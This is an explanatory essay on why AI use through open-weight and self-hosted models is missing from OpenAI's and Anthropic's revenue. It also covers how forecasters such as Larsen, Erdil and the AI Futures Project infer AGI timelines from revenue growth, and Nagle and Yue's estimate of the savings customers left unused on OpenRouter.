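# Open-weight and self-hosted AI use missing from developer revenue

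## How AI use does or does not become developer revenue

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can directly measure how near it is, so some forecasters estimate its arrival date from AI developers' revenue, a method called revenue-based timeline inference. They reason that customers pay for what is useful to them, so the revenue of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) indicates how much useful work AI does and how fast that amount is growing. But a good deal of AI use runs on models that anyone can download, and neither company earns anything from it, so their revenue doesn't reflect that use.

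A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model writes in reply to a given input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it, even if the licence restricts other uses. A closed model is available only through its developer or a company the developer has licensed. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

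Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Companies count and bill it in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Frontier-lab revenue is what the developers of the leading closed models, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, earn from outside customers. The press usually gives it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to The Decoder, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is well above what it earned over the year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites the prospectus for its revenue over the whole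 of that year, which was $4.585 billion.

### One job, six routes

Suppose a firm wants a model to summarise thousands of customer support tickets a day, turning each 400-token ticket into a 50-token summary. The firm can do this in at least six ways, which differ in who receives the money.

The simplest option is to send the tickets to a closed model through its developer's own API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The firm pays OpenAI or Anthropic by the token, and the whole payment counts as frontier-lab revenue. Even with a closed model, however, revenue does not always rise with use. Rijo notes that Anthropic earns revenue from both metered use and subscriptions. An employee who pastes tickets into a chat window under a flat monthly fee can double the number of tokens used without increasing Anthropic's revenue.

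The firm can also buy the same closed model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which collects the payment and splits it with the developer. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). An accounting choice can greatly change how much of the sale appears in the developer's revenue.

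DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models and also sells access to them through an API. If a firm uses that API, the sale appears in DeepSeek's accounts, not in those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Instead of buying from DeepSeek, the firm can buy from an inference provider, a company that runs models, often other developers' open-weight ones, and sells the output by the token. The provider can download the same weights, run them on its own servers and keep what the firm pays, in which case DeepSeek typically receives nothing. The firm may reach the provider through a routing platform, a service such as OpenRouter or Vercel AI Gateway that passes requests to many models through one interface. Routing platforms also carry closed models, and Anthropic gets paid when a request goes to Claude, so the use of a routing platform does not by itself show whose revenue rises.

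A firm can also self-host, which means running the weights itself on hardware it owns or rents, with no payment per token. The firm still pays for chips, electricity and engineers' time, but an invoice for a thousand hours of a rented chip is the same whether the chip runs a language model or a weather simulation. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites media reports that several European firms, including Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models in their own systems.

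Finally, the firm can buy a finished product whose maker built an AI feature on open weights, such as helpdesk software with a "summarise" button. The firm pays for a software subscription, which the vendor records as software revenue. The vendor may in turn pay the model's developer or an inference provider to run the model, or it may run the model on its own machines. Adding the vendor's revenue to the provider's counts the same AI use twice. The model can also be built into a physical product. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open models as a means of low-cost deployment across factories, logistics networks and robotics. A factory that buys a robot arm does not get a separate bill for the model inside it.

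### Three kinds of absence

"Missing from revenue" can therefore mean three things. AI use may be missing from frontier-lab revenue while another developer earns money from it. It may be missing from all model developers' revenue while a company that develops no models earns money from it. Or it may be missing from any revenue for AI output because nobody sells the output.

| Route | Who receives the payment | In frontier-lab revenue? | In any model developer's revenue? | In any revenue for AI output? |
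|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's API | OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model, through a cloud | Cloud company and developer | In full or in part | In full or in part | Yes |
| Open weights, developer's API | The developer, such as DeepSeek | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights, unrelated inference provider | The provider | No | No, apart from any licence fee | Yes |
| Open weights, self-hosted | Sellers of hardware, power or machine time | No | No | No |
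| Product built on open weights | The product's vendor | No | Only if the vendor buys from the developer | Only if someone charges for the AI part |

Self-hosted use is missing from developer revenue in all three senses, use through an unrelated provider in two of them, and use of DeepSeek's own API in one. A forecaster can account for use of DeepSeek's API by adding other developers' revenue to the total. That revenue is modest so far. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Counting use through unrelated providers also requires those providers' accounts. Even complete accounts would not capture self-hosted use, so the evidence for it has to come from downloads, surveys and hardware.

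Some AI use besides self-hosting also brings in no revenue for the output. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone, without a signal. Closed models can also be used without producing revenue when the developer offers them for free. In early 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported 4 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models. Epoch AI multiplied that by the list price and got at most $220 million a year, which it thought was probably too high because most of the tokens likely came from a free app. No outside customer pays for the AI that a laboratory's own staff use, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month.

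The missing share is the fraction of total AI use that does not appear in frontier-lab revenue, and its value depends on whether use is measured in tokens or money. Say the ticket-summarising firm sends half its tokens to a closed model's API and half to an inference provider that runs an open-weight model and charges a third as much per token. The open-weight model's token share, its fraction of all tokens, is then 50%, while its spend share, its fraction of all money spent on tokens, is 25%. A good part of the disagreement over how much AI use is missing from revenue arises because some writers mean the token share and others the spend share.

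### The full price or the developer's cut

OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (the gross method), while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (the net method), according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent, based on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for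 sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

Cloud partners take different shares of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts 20 cents as revenue, according to people who spoke to Semafor. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, relays a Reuters calculation from a draft prospectus that about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's cloud sales went to Amazon or Google in 2025 ($351 million on sales of some $2.16 billion). So $100 of ticket summaries bought through a cloud adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue, of which it keeps about $84. The same purchase from OpenAI adds roughly $20 to its revenue. If a customer moves from OpenAI's own API to Azure and keeps summarising the same tickets at the same price, OpenAI's reported revenue from that work falls by four-fifths. Semafor adds that the percentages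 vary between partnerships, which makes an exact conversion difficult.

How a company counts sales made through cloud partners can change its reported revenue by billions of dollars. News outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $70 billion. Mills reported in October that it was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. The higher number came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic states its own. Epoch AI has since recorded $50 billion in its database, with a note that the $70 billion included cloud partners' revenue that OpenAI never received.

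The $20 billion is real spending on AI that is missing from frontier-lab revenue, but it went on OpenAI's closed models, so it doesn't measure open-weight use. Most published totals mix two measures by adding OpenAI's net revenue to Anthropic's gross revenue. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, as You and Bye point out about their own total. Gross revenue is probably better for measuring use, as opposed to judging either company as an investment, because it is closer to what customers paid.

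### What Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI publishes some of the most detailed public estimates of AI developers' revenue. Which of the six routes appear in those estimates depends on what Epoch AI counts as revenue. For 2023 and 2024, it counted only what a company earned from outside customers with models it had developed itself.

Counting only revenue from outside customers leaves out internal use. Google DeepMind reported revenue of £1.5 billion for 2023, but other parts of its corporate group paid that money for research, so Epoch instead estimated DeepMind's customer revenue from web traffic and app data. Epoch also excluded what Google earns when a model's answer appears above its search results, though it acknowledged that such internal revenue might be much larger than the customer revenue from DeepMind's models.

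The restriction to in-house models excludes resellers. Microsoft reportedly had AI revenue of $13 billion a year in January 2025, perhaps the most of any company, but Epoch excluded it because Microsoft's Copilot and Azure sell access to models from OpenAI and others. This makes sense for closed models, because part of what a customer pays Microsoft for an OpenAI model is already in OpenAI's revenue and would be counted twice. But when an unrelated provider sells output from DeepSeek's open weights, DeepSeek records no revenue from the sale, so excluding the provider omits the sale entirely.

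Epoch AI's current database, *AI companies*, prioritizes revenue data from "pure-play" AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not yet cover Alibaba, which develops the widely used Qwen models, because too little data is available. These choices are sensible for a database about developers, but they make it a poor source on AI use that developers do not sell.

Meta shows how much a developer's revenue can understate the use of its models. According to Epoch AI, in early 2025 Meta probably had about as many AI chips as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main models, the Llama series, were open-weight, and it offered them to the public through a free chat website, with no paid API. Meta had licensing agreements with cloud companies that hosted Llama, but these did not appear to bring in much. If the ticket-summarising firm had used Llama then, it would have paid a cloud company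 or an inference provider, or made no per-token payment at all. Meta may well have gained a great deal from putting Llama into its own products, but Epoch's rule on outside customers excludes that gain too. This account covers only early 2025, not how Meta releases or sells its models today.

### "Chinese" does not mean "open-weight"

"Chinese" and "open-weight" describe different sets of models, but writers on this subject often use the words interchangeably, and the published counts make them easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the top ten models on OpenRouter came from Chinese companies at one point in mid-July 2026. For August, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten by tokens. Fortune sorted the models by country and Mozilla by whether anyone can download them, so the two numbers do not measure a change from July to August. The categories overlap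 heavily. Seven of Mozilla's eight models were Chinese-built, and BOFIT finds that four of the five best-performing open-weight models are Chinese.

ByteDance, a Chinese company, sold Doubao-1.5-pro without releasing its weights, while some developers outside China do release theirs. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google with Gemma and Nvidia with Nemotron. Whether a model is open or closed affects who earns money from its use. A firm that pays ByteDance for a closed model adds to a developer's revenue, though not to a frontier lab's. OpenAI earns nothing when a firm uses gpt-oss on its own servers to summarise its tickets.

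## The case for reading AI timelines from developer revenue

In 2026, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used revenue to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and he argued that it might keep growing at that rate. He thought the leading AI company would probably earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. If the trend continued, Anthropic would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

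Larsen used "AGI" to mean AI so useful that AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the human researchers. Larsen set the lower limit at $100 billion because AGI before the end of 2026 seemed unlikely, not because of any estimate of what a company with AGI would earn. The upper limit has a firmer basis, because a company earning $10 trillion would take in about a tenth of world output, and the AI industry as a whole perhaps half or more, which is hard to imagine if AI still could not do most kinds of work. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, but revenue that grows tenfold a year would go from one to the other in two years, so even this vague premise gives a narrow window.

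A forecaster who extrapolates computing power has to decide how much AGI needs, and one who extrapolates benchmark scores has to decide which score amounts to AGI. Larsen had little confidence in any answer to either question, and preferred revenue because it tracks AI's effects on the world more directly. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who expects AGI to take much longer, also favors revenue. Erdil (2025) wrote in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that revenue trends are "probably the most reliable to look at".

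Larsen doubted that the trend would hold, but could not say when it would break and could imagine it continuing until AGI. One reply cited limited computing power as a reason to expect a break. Anthropic had raised revenue partly by giving customers a larger share of its computing power. If that computing power only triples in a year, Anthropic must earn about three times as much per unit to increase revenue tenfold, and must do so again the next year.

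### The charge of circularity

In another reply, a critic called the reasoning circular, since Anthropic cannot earn $10 trillion a year without AGI and anyone who predicts that revenue has already assumed AGI. The critic compared it to arguing that a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks must be a mutant, because on that trend it will outgrow every known dog and only a mutant could do so. Larsen answered that we have seen many puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything humans do in the economy. The critic accepted this but maintained that any evidence that Anthropic will take over much of the economy must also be evidence that it will build AGI, so forecasters should present that evidence directly.

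A third participant thought the only problem was the word "AGI". Without it, the argument is that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if revenue keeps growing as it has. This seems right, because past revenue is observed rather than assumed, and a long run of fast growth makes further growth more likely.

The objection does expose a weakness in Larsen's range, though. Revenue at the lower end is poor evidence of AGI. Another reply pointed out that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. The response was that Walmart mostly captures money people would have spent anyway, whereas AI companies have to create new spending. Revenue at the upper end would be strong evidence of AGI, but a forecast that Anthropic will reach that revenue is only as strong as the reasons for expecting its models to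 keep improving.

How fast revenue grows matters as well as how high it gets. Some participants thought that AI not much better than today's could earn $10 trillion a year after spreading through the economy for a decade. It would be very unlikely to earn that much by 2029, because businesses would not have time to rebuild their products and working methods around it. Only AI that could directly replace human professionals would earn that much so quickly. On this version of the argument, revenue of $10 trillion a year would point to AGI if developers reached it in 2029, but might not if they reached it in 2036.

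### Revenue in 2026

Larsen's trend comes from a single company that was catching up with a larger rival. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates together, as You and Bye do, removes the effect of one catching up with the other. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew about 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 it was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, but the combined growth of these two has sped up.

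Anthropic's growth has since been uneven. Willison (2026) collected the company's own statements of its run rate, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. You and Bye cite reports of $65 billion at the end of July. The newest figure, about $81 billion on 31 October, comes from a filing Anthropic made ahead of its stock listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) puts the increase over the previous month at $10 billion, which implies a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September. Anthropic therefore added about $6 billion in August and September combined, then $10 billion in October.

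Growth in quarterly revenue slowed too. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reported $17 billion for the third. Revenue therefore grew about 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only about 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times its level a year earlier, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127%*, so Larsen's tenfold trend held on that measure.

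Readers of the filings disagree about future revenue growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged in late October that growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October run rate fits that. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, points to a warning in the fine print that growth may slow sharply. Companies selling shares routinely list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence either way.

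*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects its run rate to rise from about $50 billion in September to $70 billion by the end of the year. So the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $121 billion at the end of September, four times what it was at the start of the year. If OpenAI meets its forecast and Anthropic adds another $10 billion in each of November and December, they will end 2026 at about $170 billion, having grown faster than in 2025. These totals still mix gross and net revenue.

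Revenue also helps cause AI progress. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Anthropic's recent finances show how large this loop has become. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes reports that it has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Slower revenue growth would make those commitments harder to pay for, and so would probably slow AI progress too.

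### How long the growth can last

You and Bye offer an extrapolation that they call very naive. If the two companies' revenue triples every year, it will grow about tenfold every two years and a thousandfold in six. They now earn roughly a thousandth of world output, so in about six years their revenue would equal today's entire world economy. You and Bye do not think this is a reasonable forecast, but they use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI "will have dramatically reshaped the entire economy".

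The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. The table starts from Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and shows when, at four constant growth rates, the company would reach Larsen's two limits and the midpoint between them.

| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Fivefold | December 2026 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
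| Threefold | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| Twofold | February 2027 | June 2030 | October 2033 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14% in October, a rate equivalent to nearly fivefold growth a year. If Anthropic kept that up, it would reach $10 trillion less than a year later than on Larsen's trend. If its revenue instead doubled each year, which would be extraordinary for any other company of this size, it would get there almost five years later than on Larsen's trend.

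Assuming a constant growth rate is itself optimistic. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue grew 13.8-fold a year between March and December 2023, and 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025. You and Bye think Anthropic's surge could slow in the same way. ChatGPT turned a niche product into a business with a $1 billion run rate, after which OpenAI's growth settled at about threefold a year. Coding agents may have passed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and growth could slow once most programmers use them. It would speed up again if models passed another threshold, such as doing large projects alone or automating office work outside programming. Past revenue cannot show how many such thresholds lie ahead, because that depends on what AI will be able to do.

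Replies to Larsen also discussed precedents. Technology companies very rarely keep doubling every year once they earn more than $1 billion. Zoom and Moderna briefly grew faster than that during the pandemic, but their growth then collapsed. Nvidia is a more encouraging precedent because it kept doubling yearly after its run rate passed $100 billion, but its growth comes from the same AI boom, so it is hardly independent evidence.

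Erdil uses the same kind of extrapolation to argue for long timelines, but with Nvidia's revenue, partly because it covers everyone who buys data-centre chips and not just the AI laboratories. It therefore includes some of the open-weight use that frontier-lab revenue leaves out. Erdil's milestone is the full automation of remote work, and the revenue threshold is based on the wages paid for that work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, which gives about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide total would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same annual rate, it would reach $20 trillion seven or eight years after April 2025.

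Erdil does not expect revenue to keep growing at its recent rate. Since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding a roughly constant $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Erdil chooses a path between a constant growth rate and a straight line, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This gives a median of about 20 years until full automation, and a 30% chance of it within ten.

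Larsen and Erdil agree on the method but disagree about how fast growth will decay. Their milestones also differ, and AI could become indispensable to AI research well before it could do every remote job. The evidence since April 2025 favours Larsen on the rate of decay, because the frontier laboratories' combined revenue growth has accelerated, whereas a curve like Erdil's would have shown it slowing. But eighteen months of acceleration is weak evidence about the 2030s, when most of Erdil's 20 years fall.

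### Revenue inside a larger model

Larsen's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives revenue less weight than Larsen's argument might suggest. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In the post introducing the model, the project also extrapolated AI revenue until it made up most of the world economy, which pointed to the early 2030s. Its forecasters found this useful but considered it much weaker evidence than their model. Start-ups' growth usually slows a lot as they get bigger, so a constant growth rate is a bad default. The obvious alternative is to extrapolate from other start-ups that once grew this fast, but none of them grew to the size of the world economy, so this method implies that AGI will never come. To choose a path between those two results, a forecaster has to judge what AI will be able to do, and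 much of the appeal of using revenue was that it avoided this judgement.

One response to the project was that unusually persistent growth is informative even if nobody can extrapolate it. Most companies find one successful product and then slow down. A company that still more than doubles every year at around $100 billion in revenue must keep producing new successful products, which suggests that the technology keeps becoming more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic were far below $100 billion at the time. Anthropic is now close to it and has grown ninefold in ten months.

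The AI Futures Project added revenue to its timelines model in its mid-2026 update. The model forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model now has three ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to qualify. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the second extrapolates coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies), and the third uses the leading developer's revenue.

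The revenue method relates revenue to capability, which it measures on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the leading company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives. The forecast depends on time only through the index, so it changes if data-centre construction slows or if AI speeds up AI research. A plain revenue trend would miss both. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters assume five- to sevenfold because they expect a slowdown. They also acknowledge that the relationship leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as higher profit margins and the share of computing power that a company devotes to customers.

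The AI Futures Project gives the most weight to coding uplift because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the revenue it would bring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2x, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months until total uplift reaches 20x, which takes about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already held.

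### Why open-weight use might not matter

People who rely on frontier-lab revenue can give two reasons for leaving out open-weight models. The first is that other model developers take in little money. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. The estimate avoids counting the same dollar twice. According to The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, when a customer pays $100 to Cursor, a maker of programming software, about $60 goes on to Anthropic or OpenAI, and about $30 of that goes to a cloud company. Adding up the three companies' sales would give about $190, but Exponential View counts only the customer's $100.

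By August, when You and Bye put the two laboratories at $105 billion, the same newsletter's estimate for the whole market was approaching $200 billion, so the two companies received a little over half. The rest includes what Cursor and other application makers keep, so it is not mainly open-weight revenue. The June estimate is already out of date. The latest run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion, and if their share has not changed much, the whole market is now between $220 billion and $250 billion.

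You and Bye also state that every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese laboratories and the French company Mistral, had a run rate below $1 billion. There are probably exceptions by now, because some of the underlying numbers date from late 2025 and revenue in this industry can triple in a year. If China's six leading AI firms still earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, the six together take in more than $10 billion. At least one must then earn well over $1 billion, although it may be a large internet group rather than a dedicated developer. Adding all six would still raise the total by only a tenth, which is about one month's growth if revenue triples in a year.

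This reason applies only to paid use. Exponential View starts from what customers spend on AI, so the $175 billion excludes self-hosted use.

The other reason holds however much use is missing. A timeline forecast concerns when the best AI will pass some threshold, and the best models are closed. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, about seven months behind the leading American models on the Epoch index. Whatever a company now does with an open-weight model, a closed model could probably have done some months earlier, when customers had no cheaper way to get it. On this view, frontier-lab revenue shows what people will pay for abilities that only the newest models have, and the use of cheaper models with older abilities is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The argument is weaker if those cheaper models force the labs to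 cut their prices, because revenue from even the newest models can then grow more slowly than their usefulness.

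## The case that developer revenue overlooks much AI use

The case against relying on revenue begins with open source software, which anyone may copy, use and change. Businesses everywhere depend on it, but little of that use shows up in sales figures. *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025) attributes this to the software's price of zero and the lack of a central count of copies. If open-weight models are following the same pattern, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue will miss a large part of AI use.

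### Putting a price on free software

Apache is a program that sends web pages to people's browsers. It descends from software written at the University of Illinois with public money, and in 2013 it ran 57% of the million busiest websites. Its users paid nothing for it. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*, Greenstein and Nagle (2013) used "digital dark matter" to mean unpriced digital goods like Apache, which firms can copy without limit and use to produce other things.

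Greenstein and Nagle valued Apache by estimating the cost of a paid substitute. They scanned 15.9 million American internet addresses, about 1% of the total, and found Apache at 44,211 of them, which scales up to about 4.3 million servers nationwide. Microsoft's competing web server came with Windows, so they used the price of a Windows licence. Replacing every copy of Apache would have cost $2 billion at $469 per licence, the price of the edition meant for web servers, or $12.8 billion at $2,999, the price of a much fuller edition. Those sums were 1.3% and 8.7% of the value of all the packaged software that American businesses owned. They thought the true value was closer to the higher figure, partly because their scan could not reach servers inside company networks.

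Free software can also lead economists to misjudge what makes firms productive. A firm that installs Apache may buy a computer to run it and hire someone to maintain it, and standard methods then attribute the whole gain to the computer and the employee. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and rents chips to run it would look much the same in the statistics. Greenstein and Nagle judged this misattribution to be small for Apache alone. In *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, Murcianogoroff, Zhuo and Greenstein followed server software over a longer period and found that free updates do distort such analyses.

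In a 2024 working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tried to estimate the value of all widely used open source software. The Stack reports a supply-side value of $4.15 billion and a demand-side value of $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The supply-side value, as the Open Logistics Foundation explains, is what it would cost to write the most commonly used programs again from scratch. The demand-side value is what all the firms using those programs would spend if each had to buy or build its own replacement. TechCentral compares the demand-side value with the $3.4 trillion that the world spent on commercial software in 2020. This comparison leads to the paper's best-known finding, that firms would have to spend about three and a half times as much on software if open source software didn't exist.

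Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, called the paper fundamentally flawed and pointed out that the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, had sponsored it. The $8.8 trillion estimate is hard to take literally. If Apache vanished, one company would write a new web server and sell it to the rest, as Microsoft already did, which would cost far less in total than thousands of firms each writing their own. The estimate is also lopsided, since heise online's *Harvard study* notes that more than $5 trillion of it comes from software in a single programming language, Go. A reader can safely conclude that open source software is worth more than zero, but not much about how much more.

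The comparison with AI is also limited because a copy of Apache costs very little to run, whereas a language model needs expensive chips to produce every token. Most open-weight use therefore shows up in somebody's spending.

### What buyers chose on OpenRouter in 2025

Frank Nagle worked on both of these valuations and is now, according to TFiR, chief economist of the Linux Foundation. He thinks open models are repeating the history of open source software by creating value well before people in the market notice it. To measure this value in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily token counts and prices for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They matched the models to their scores on four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and LMArena, where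 people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of spending. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $4.2 million on closed models from the leading developers and $142,000 on open ones. Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million. DeepSeek's brought in $76,000, the most of any open developer's, but much of that would have gone to the companies running them.

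The gap between the two shares comes almost entirely from price. Weighted by use, a token from an open model cost about 16% as much as one from a closed model. If a closed token costs $1, then out of 100 tokens on the platform, the 79 closed ones cost $79 and the 21 open ones cost about $3, which is 4% of the total.

Competition explains much of the price difference. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 companies sold output from DeepSeek-V3 and undercut one another. Having several sellers did not lower the price of Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that five services offered at the same price.

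The difference in measured quality was much smaller. On GPQA, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Open developers were also catching up faster. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue next compared models with similar prices and scores, and open ones still received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones. They stress that this correlation does not show that openness itself puts customers off. The result was also no longer statistically significant when they allowed the effects of price and test scores to differ between open and closed models. In one case, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on both science questions and programming at about a tenth of the price, but customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

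### How the paper gets to $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to cheaper models. For each closed model on OpenRouter in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it in their calculation. If several qualified, they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, or the best value for money. They repeated this for each of the four tests.

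About 92% of closed models, which handled 79% of closed-model tokens, had an open alternative that was both better and cheaper. Switching to these alternatives would have cut the average price by 71%, from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and raised average test scores by 14%. Depending on the test and the rule for choosing a replacement, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their spending, with a median of 70.6%. On OpenRouter, those savings would have been between $104 million and $146 million a year.

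OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less, so Nagle and Yue needed an estimate of the rest. They used survey estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put spending on model APIs at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve through the two numbers to estimate spending in the second half of 2025, then applied the 70.6% saving to the whole year. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Their appendix gives two others that fit the survey equally well, and the last column below shows the result of applying the same saving to each.

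| Growth curve | Second half of 2025 | All of 2025 | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $12.8 billion | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Power law | $16.5 billion | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Exponential | $26.7 billion | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |

Nagle and Yue's estimate of $35.1 billion looks too high, although they call it conservative because two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's API revenue, gave $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. By You and Bye's count, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025, so the two companies must have earned well under $30 billion that year, including all ChatGPT subscriptions. Google's API sales and Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models would account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If the 70.6% figure is right, a saving of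 around $15 billion is easier to believe.

That percentage assumes that OpenRouter's customers buy the same mix of models as everyone else. They probably use open models more than most API customers do, because they chose a service built for switching between models. But OpenRouter's data exclude models that firms run on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue left out chat subscriptions and customised models. They argue that their sample understates the unused savings, since even people who like to switch seldom did.

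### Unused value is not hidden use

Customers paid the $24.8 billion, mostly to closed developers, so it is already in those companies' revenue and does not measure the AI use that revenue misses. Nagle and Yue claim that these customers could have had the same work done for less.

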